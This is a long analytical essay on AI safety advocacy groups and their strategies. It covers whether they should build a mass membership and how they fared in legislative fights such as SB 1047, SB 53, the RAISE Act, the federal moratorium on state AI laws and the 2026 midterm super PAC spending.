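ControlAI, an offshoot of an AI startup, is the most professional of the activist groups and is best known for persuading British legislators to sign a statement on the risk of extinction, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It once flew a blimp over an international AI summit, but it does not organize demonstrations. Encode lobbies and claims to speak for young people, and it has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

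Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and left because it did not allow illegal protest. Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices in 2025. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reported that the company did not respond. Pull the Plug, a British group that also favors direct action, has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about how companies develop AI.

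Two American groups are trying to reach people who have never heard of AI safety. Humans First holds small local meetings. One in Manhattan drew about 75 people, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, is trying more deliberately to build a lasting organization. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams, mostly in states that vote early in presidential primaries. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, has directed it since August. The group wants the winner of the 2028 election to take executive action on AI in early 2029.

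In the table, a dash means that the figure is unknown.

| Group | People | Local activity | Money | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Thousands of supporters; over 100 paying members in France | Groups in 17 countries | Under $600,000, 2023 to mid-2026 | Federation without general elections |
| PauseAI US | – | Groups under approved volunteer leaders | $200,000 grant in 2026, plus gifts | Staff organization with volunteers |
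| Humans in Control | – | First teams and chapters | Large and small donations | Staff organization with volunteers |
| Humans First | – | Small meetings | – | Staff organization with volunteers |
| ControlAI | – | – | – | Staff organization |
| Encode | – | – | Grants, including from the Future of Life Institute | Staff organization |
| Pull the Plug | About 300 members | Small protest teams | One anonymous funder, perhaps others | Protest group |
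| Stop AI | – | Protests in San Francisco | – | Protest group |
| Future of Life Institute | Over 70,000 newsletter subscribers | – | Large gifts | Foundation with a mailing list |

None of these groups is known to let its members elect the national leaders. The only large number in the table is a count of newsletter subscribers, who have agreed only to receive the newsletter.

### Polls, letters, employees and money

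A legislator who is unsure about an AI bill will want to know how many votes she might lose over it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a survey in which 72 percent of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Neither result shows how many people would change their vote over AI.

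Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favor a bill and 20,000 oppose it. If one supporter in 200 and one opponent in 20 would switch votes over the issue, a legislator who backs the bill gains 350 votes and loses 1,000, for a net loss of 650. An organized constituency can increase the share of supporters who would switch, and it can also convince her that this share is higher than she thought.

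Polls are even less help on catastrophic risk. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A legislator could respond to most of those worries without addressing the danger that AI safety organizations care about most.

Open letters can make it easier for a policymaker to take an unusual position, because colleagues have already taken it. Sixty policymakers signed a letter that PauseAI's British group addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. But signing requires little of the signer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public statement on AI risk in May 2023, and his company went on building more powerful systems.

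A letter carries more weight when the organizations that sign it have members. According to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, the Pro-Human AI Declaration grew out of meetings that the Future of Life Institute organized and has the support of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, and conservative and religious groups. A legislator knows that there are teachers in her district, but she doesn't know how many of them have heard of the declaration.

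AI company employees are too few to threaten a legislator's seat, and most of them live in a handful of districts. But they can tell her things that outsiders cannot, and they have some power over their employers. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, after its workers protested, as Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts. Coxon's resignation also brought PauseAI far more volunteers that week than the attack on Hugging Face had in the week it happened. However, employees who speak out can lose their jobs, and many have a financial interest in the company's success.

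Campaign money can directly threaten a legislator's seat. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is over 130 times what PauseAI had available over three years. The industry's network, Leading the Future, claims $140 million, so supporters of regulation can be outspent. Advertising also doesn't organize people in the district to watch how the winner votes.

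### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that organizing the public would do more harm than good. He thinks people join a movement for a specific demand and treat a change of demand as betrayal, but useful AI policies keep changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would already be campaigning for something obsolete.

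Members would also have trouble telling whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see what works from the number of deaths. No such number exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leicht therefore expects simpler and more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, to take over. Legislators could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

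Leicht also argues that AI safety organizations could lose legislators' trust that their campaigns reflect public opinion. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly because they believed voters really objected to the ban. Leicht points out that legislators care about the 5,000 people in a campaign mainly as evidence of what everyone else thinks. Those people are much weaker evidence if organizers with rich funders assembled them.

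A standard formula for updating beliefs makes the point clearer:

odds after seeing a crowd = odds before × P(crowd if voters care) ÷ P(crowd if they don't)

If a crowd appears, say, 60 percent of the time when voters care about an issue and 6 percent of the time when they don't, seeing one multiplies the odds that voters care by ten. If paid organizers raise those chances to 80 and 40 percent, seeing a crowd only doubles the odds, even if everyone in it is sincere. Leicht worries that legislators would apply the same discount to unorganized support, including support that already exists.

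He would rather see several narrow groups that speak for particular people, and gives Encode as an example. Such groups would be harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do less damage to researchers and policy experts.

### How the warnings held up

Humans First soon drew the accusation that Leicht expected. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the MAGA-branded campaign to effective altruists. The Daily Wire called the branding fake, noting that one organizer came from the climate group Sunrise Movement and that the campaign used software marketed to progressives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* complained that the website did not name the founders. These conservative outlets were hostile, but the readers who trust them are the people Humans First most needed to persuade.

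It is harder to show that the accusation changed any legislator's mind. Critics also make it against groups with no popular following. In 2023 they attacked AI fellowships in Congress on similar grounds, and the Washington Examiner repeats an estimate that the movement spent $5.9 billion in six years, a total that includes lobbying and grantmaking as well as campaigns. Staying away from the public would therefore not have prevented the accusation. Humans First seems to have made things worse by presenting itself in a way that didn't match its origins. Humans in Control publishes its gift policy, which allows donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives, so critics have less to expose.

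Leicht also predicted guilt by association. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the man police arrested had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered the two groups together as organizations facing questions, though they had split over whether to break the law.

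As with checkbook membership, an organization with an open chat server has many names on file but knows few of the people. Meeting in person only partly solves this. In November 2025 Stop AI reported that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and the group could do little except denounce him and warn the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's volunteer numbers rose sharply five months after the attack on Altman's home, so the attack doesn't seem to have deterred recruits, though its effect on legislators is unknown.

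Moderate groups can benefit from militant ones. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, found that Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades drew attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then made progress. Leicht accepts that this happens when the public can tell the groups apart, but many people probably can't yet tell PauseAI from Stop AI.

His argument about changing demands is weaker, because it applies mainly to detailed demands. Most people who supported clean air in 1970 had no view on the permitted level of sulfur dioxide and left that to lawyers and scientists. One of Humans in Control's three principles, "We should not build AI we cannot control," would still apply after most changes in technology. But a legislator could not use it to decide which bill to support, so members would have to trust experts to choose. Changing demands are a bigger problem for PauseAI,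 which says it would drop the pause if something better came along, but also that a movement needs a single clear demand.

### The case for organizing the public

PauseAI's leaders argue that some politicians already accept the danger but do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference and asked for more public support. This is one politician's remark to campaigners, and she may have been politely avoiding a commitment. Still, the 2025 Senate vote supports their general point, since Leicht himself credits it partly to popular opposition that Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster, helped to channel. Bannon already had an audience, which the AI safety groups had done little to build.

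Advocates also argue that policies experts win quietly are easy to undo. Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the European Union has moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. But public support doesn't reliably protect an executive order from the next president. American environmental groups had millions of members, and executive policy on their issues still shifted back and forth as the presidency changed parties.

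Alex McCoy of Humans First makes a more modest argument that is harder to answer. He told Transformer that Congress will pass something about AI and that the organized groups that take part will shape it. If AI safety organizations stay away, unions, parents and companies will write the law without them. Leicht could accept this and still prefer that only narrow groups take part.

The last part of the case is that a crisis may create only a short period in which laws can pass, and training chapter leaders takes longer than two weeks. Waging Nonviolence wrote in 2025 that a movement needs grievances, a triggering event, leaders, resources and political openings, and that AI had not yet had its triggering event. Events in the summer of 2026 came close to being one, but PauseAI was then a few months from running out of money.

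Even with money, growth might be too slow. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200 at a later march in San Francisco. PauseAI's British director finds hope in the campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took 20 years to win its first major law. PauseAI concedes that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without any mass movement, but replies that far larger financial interests oppose restrictions now, which seems right.

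### Wider goals and one party

AI Impacts draws two warnings from environmentalism that apply to any attempt to recruit widely. Environmental groups took up their allies' other causes, and they worked with rising Democrats but did not seek out rising Republicans. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change, so environmental groups still had time to find allies on the right.

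Suppose 60 percent of voters favor an AI safety law, and a group campaigning for it adds positions on two unrelated issues. If half of its remaining supporters accept each position, only 15 percent of voters agree with the group on everything. The loss would usually be smaller, because people's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. But the remaining supporters would mostly belong to one party, which may be a bigger obstacle to passing laws than having fewer supporters.

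AI Impacts admits that this is a single case, and that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks worked hard to divide the parties. It doesn't discuss the financial reason environmental groups also had to take sides. The Sierra Club grew fastest when it had a Republican president to oppose, so an organization that depends on members may gain income from the partisanship that loses it votes in Congress.

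AI groups are starting to face the same partisan pull. Formosa Deportiva suggests that Trump may be one of the movement's best recruiters because he wants AI companies to police themselves. Democrats are running on AI safety platforms and proposing moratoriums on data centers, and former Obama and Biden officials have set up a group to shape the party's position before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). PauseAI US says it must avoid the polarization that overtook climate policy "at all costs." For now, the issue divides both parties internally, and the movement has not sided with either one. Bannon and the teachers' union have both signed the same declaration.

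### Neighbors, parents and workers

AI Impacts also observes that local issues tend to cut across party lines, which makes opposition to data centers attractive to organizers. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centers, the supporter list of a rural conservation charity grew from 400 to 4,000. Its members study cooling systems and file information requests. National AI safety groups have struggled to start this kind of local work.

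These people are full constituents, but their interest in AI may not extend beyond the valley. A company could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else or paying for a new power line, and still train the same model. They share a goal with AI safety groups only while they want less computing power built anywhere, which would be the aim of a national moratorium but not of most planning disputes.

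Parents' groups have a similar limit. Spitfire News reported that Humans First pressed Florida's house speaker to allow a vote on a bill that, among other things, required a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. Such a law could satisfy most of the parents who wanted it without making a dangerous model any less likely. Humans in Control lists, among the reasons it might fail, that people may care about present harms but not want to organize around losing control of AI. PauseAI reports that, during discussions after the London march, people who had joined over present harms came to favor a pause. They had already chosen to march with PauseAI, though, so the general public may be harder to convince.

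Workers look like the most durable allies. The threat to their jobs grows as AI systems become more capable, and a better location or an age limit doesn't remove it, so they have a continuing reason to want slower development. Unions also have dues, local branches and elected officers, which AI safety groups lack. A small coalition founded in Pittsburgh in 2026 has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each, which connects it to some 20 times as many dues-payers as PauseAI had in France.

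But a union could settle for retraining money or a contract that limits automation. The Hollywood writers and actors who struck in 2023 wanted protection from AI scripts and digital copies of themselves, which the studios could give them without any law on catastrophic risk. AI safety groups could call union members a constituency for such a law if some of them would vote against an otherwise friendly legislator who opposed it, but no union has yet tested whether they would.

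## How AI safety groups have fared in legislative fights

In 2024 three nonprofits campaigned for their AI safety bill, SB 1047, in California, relying largely on other organizations' members. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following summer Congress considered banning most state AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In both fights unions, child-safety groups or elected officials supplied most of the pressure from constituents, so reliance on outside groups doesn't explain why the results differed.

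### The SB 1047 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and take precautions, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. They would also have had to be able to turn off models they controlled and to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

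The three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, the sponsors put both sets of wishes in one text. A coalition therefore shaped the bill from early on.

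Industry pressure changed SB 1047 before the veto. In August 2024 Wiener gave up a new state division to oversee the models, the threat of perjury charges over false safety statements, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. A nine-member board inside an existing agency would oversee the models instead, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about an earlier version, then said the bill was good on balance. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it. The Assembly passed it by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

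The sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had an impressive list of supporters. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they named the state labor federation, the service employees, the food workers, the iron workers and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. They also named the National Organization for Women, Parents Together and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, but no churches.

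A list like this doesn't show how hard anyone worked. SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was in the legislature and wrote to Newsom only on September 9, about three weeks before the veto. What the union most wanted from him that year was his signature on two other bills, on AI in entertainment, and he signed both at its headquarters that month, before he vetoed SB 1047.

The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 signatures on a petition. California had about 22 million registered voters. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, Astral Codex Ten reports. If registered voters felt the same way and no one called twice, about one supporter in 3,400 picked up the phone. (A YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024) found support of nearly 80 percent among voters nationally.)

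Newsom's veto message said the bill could give people a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Supporters didn't believe him. The newsletter thezvi argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to draw a veto, and suggested that Newsom was worried about innovation, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of running for president. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* both blamed the tech industry. Astral Codex Ten named the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

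These explanations could all be true, but one has the best record because someone offered it before the decision. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry coalition, told Pluribus News that Newsom would veto the bill because he saw the industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

Thousands of organized members in California might not have changed the governor's mind. He could not run for a third term, so the state's voters could not punish him in the next election for governor. Members in the early presidential primary states might have worried him more, and Humans in Control later began organizing there. Members could also have pressed legislators to override the veto, which takes two thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with two votes more than that and the Assembly with only five fewer. But California's legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

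### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters wanted a much wider alliance. Astral Codex Ten quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who asked whether people worried about catastrophe should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions and actors. Dean Ball, a policy writer, feared that AI safety would become just another left-wing cause. He thought some of the actors backed SB 1047 simply because they disliked AI, and suggested separate, smaller bills on transparency, whistleblowers or audits.

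Wiener's next bill, SB 53, roughly followed the approach Ball favored. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophic harm, and a later draft removed a requirement for independent audits. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

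The two California bills are about as close to a controlled comparison as these fights offer, since the governor, the author and two of the sponsors were the same. The second bill demanded less, a leading company endorsed it, and a panel of experts that Newsom had convened recommended more transparency. These changes came together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The safety groups still had no membership, so they evidently didn't need one to pass a transparency law, though they might need one to pass a law that the companies would really dislike.

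New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Its sponsors, including Assembly member Alex Bores, got it through both houses by large majorities in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating a rewrite that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to SB 53. The signed law still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

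SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both passed their legislatures comfortably but then faced resistance from the governors. At that stage, a company that wants to weaken a bill has to persuade only one person, who is responsible for the whole state's economy. Chapters spread across many districts would have helped less there, because they are better at reaching legislators, most of whom had already voted for the bills.

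### How the moratorium lost

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

State officials supplied much of the opposition to the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on May 16, before the House vote, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote in early June. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked for the ban's removal. The Teamsters union and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also opposed it, and Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his show. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode lobbied against it too. These two groups had expertise and time to give to the issue but represented hardly any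 voters.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's reversal was the turning point in the fight over the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and performers' rights. Critics said the exemptions were too weak to protect much, and she withdrew her support the next day. Early on July 1 the Senate removed the ban from the bill.

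Opposition to the ban was less complete than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans for a majority of 51. The opponents succeeded by making the ban too uncomfortable for a few Republican senators, and a letter from a senator's own Republican governor or attorney general was well suited to that. A national membership the size of PauseAI's would have added very little.

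The opponents also had the easier task, because they were trying to stop something. Getting an ordinary bill through the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry a similar ban. Thirty-six attorneys general objected this time, nearly as many as in the spring, and the attempt failed. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition. State officials joined both fights to keep their own powers. That motive makes them dependable allies against federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but gives them much less reason to work for a strong federal law on catastrophic risk.

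### Pressure without a statute

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House proposed a national standard in March 2026 and that the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws, though none of these measures was a statute.

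xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The pressure may have had some effect, but Polis had signed the original only reluctantly, according to Pluribus News, so he may not have needed much persuading.

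Connecticut moved the other way. In 2024 Governor Ned Lamont blocked a broad AI bill by threatening to veto it. In May 2026 an industry association asked him to veto another, SB 5, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Both states faced the same president and the same industry, so federal pressure alone can't explain either outcome.

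The main federal proposal began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

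The bill's exceptions matter to any group that relies on other groups' supporters. States could keep their laws to protect minors, their rules for companies that merely use AI, and their consumer and other general laws, which together cover most of what parents' groups and attorneys general were defending in 2025. If those allies accepted the exceptions and stopped opposing the bill, the safety groups would have to argue over audits and incident reports alone. Blackburn's compromise with Cruz had been a cruder attempt at the same thing.

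At least one ally, the Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, still objects to the three-year provision. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That position is coherent, but a state official who holds it could be satisfied with a federal law that safety groups thought too weak.

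On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her party had won both houses of Congress 16 days earlier, and the win probably influenced her more than any letter did.

### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one for the AI industry, began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife. The group wants one light federal law to replace state rules. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026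 election*. Anthropic said its gift could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

The results below for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the results for the others come from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

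| Network | Main backers | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety donors | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors, tech workers | – | All 6 candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, two unions of teachers and professors | – | All 5 candidates it opposed lost |

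Totals from election records are lower. Gage counts $27.9 million in direct campaign spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by the groups that favor regulation. The higher figures for the first two networks come partly from the groups themselves and probably include other costs. By either count, the safety side spent more, despite the $140 million that Leading the Future had claimed. The industry's network ended the election with more than $20 million unspent.

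Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because most of its candidates were in safe seats. The same is true of the overall success rate of the crypto industry's super PAC, which Leading the Future copied. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including one for a Senate seat in South Carolina that Republicans had expected to keep.

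The largest fight was in June, when Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Sledge found that Bores accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks had spent on primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June AI money had gone into 35 elections and achieved very little.

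Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a strategic victory, in an article that Encode reproduces. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but later events partly support him. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Brockman's role that he dropped a second donation of $25 million. Conway, the investor from the SB 1047 fight and Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would give no more. The employees had something close to what Hirschman called voice, because they worked for the company and Brockman had to listen to them. Public First's advertising helped start the dispute but could not have decided its outcome.

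### What party explains

In November the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom Public First or the industry's network had backed, and each network had supported candidates from both parties. All the Democrats among them won, including Jared Moskowitz of Florida, whom the industry had helped in the primary. All the Republicans lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had backed. A voter's party seems to have mattered far more than either network's money.

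The record of the two groups that attacked candidates looks better than it is. Gage describes it as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten different candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the swing against the party.

AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. The first question combined AI with data centers, though, and the clearest results came from local ballot measures, where voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 cases across ten states. Residents could vote to keep a data center out of their county, but they can't decide by local vote whether a dangerous model is trained.

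*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who ran against data centers and won. It also reports that by the general election, both AI networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

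### Whether money can replace members

Money did help elect people who know the subject. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, will enter the House in January, and Public First backed both. A group with a lot of money and no members can evidently help an ally win a seat in Congress, at least in a good year for the ally's party.

Leading the Future has limited control over the candidates it helps elect. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. AI safety groups should expect similar disappointments. Their main threat to a legislator who changes sides is an advertising campaign up to two years later.

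Money is also more useful to the side that wants to block legislation, because access to a few senators may be enough to stop a bill or weaken it. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, replied in effect that members of Congress are now more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. Both may be right if legislators who fear voters pass the kind of weak law that Leicht predicted.

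In principle, the safety side could spend its money on recruiting members by mail, though they would be checkbook members. At the $40 a recruit assumed in the earlier mailing example, Public First's $63 million would bring in nearly 1.6 million people. But at a 1 percent response rate, that would take almost 160 million letters, about as many as all the major environmental groups sent in 2000, and the rate would surely fall long before all the letters were sent.

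Of the outside constituencies that AI safety groups have relied on, unions have most visibly stayed involved. Labor supported SB 1047 in 2024 and opposed the moratorium in 2025, and in 2026 the American Federation of Teachers and the professors' union helped pay for the Guardrails Alliance. But the unions involved were not always the same, and their aims differ somewhat from those of the safety groups. Gage says the alliance's camp sees the problem more as who controls AI than as the technology itself. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the subject could overwhelm such an alliance. So far, the unions have been more of a help than a distraction.

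### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Independent audits were among the provisions dropped from SB 53, so on paper the accord went further than California's law, but no one can enforce the accord.

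No safety group won this accord by turning out voters. The summer's incidents had alarmed the public, several of the companies' leaders were asking for restraint, and Trump preferred self-policing to legislation. Such an accord can weaken the case for a law, since a legislator who doesn't want to vote on the subject can say the companies have already agreed to behave.

### Four explanations and very few cases

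Agreement among elites fits SB 53 well, because the governor's experts had recommended transparency, but it fits SB 1047 badly, because two of the most cited AI researchers supported that bill and others opposed it. Company support fits both bills and the RAISE Act, whose final text was much easier for companies to accept. But companies support bills partly because the bills have become weaker. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass, or a mild bill may have attracted both Anthropic and Newsom.

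Public alarm over the incidents of summer 2026 may explain why Congress now has so many proposals, but it can't explain the results of 2024 and 2025, which came earlier. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. The bill, which has not become law, is close to what PauseAI wants. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new caucus on AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

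Opposition from the president or a governor fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, and Trump has so far preferred to limit state rules. The exception is the moratorium on state AI laws, which failed even though the White House wanted to restrain the states.

None of the safety groups in these fights had a large membership, so the results can't show whether one would have helped. The groups also picked fights they thought they could win without one. Proposals that would have needed strong public backing, such as the licensing system that the Center for AI Policy wanted, never came to a vote. The fights do show, however, that a few expert groups with good allies can block a bad federal provision and pass modest state laws. Whenever they asked for liability or a power to keep a model off the market, the bill either failed or became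 law without it.

The new Congress will be a harder test. If Trump vetoes an AI safety bill, its supporters will need two thirds of both houses to override him. Going by the seats decided so far, they would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favor. The remaining votes would have to come from Republicans, and in most of their districts and states, AI safety groups have money to spend but almost no supporters they can call on.
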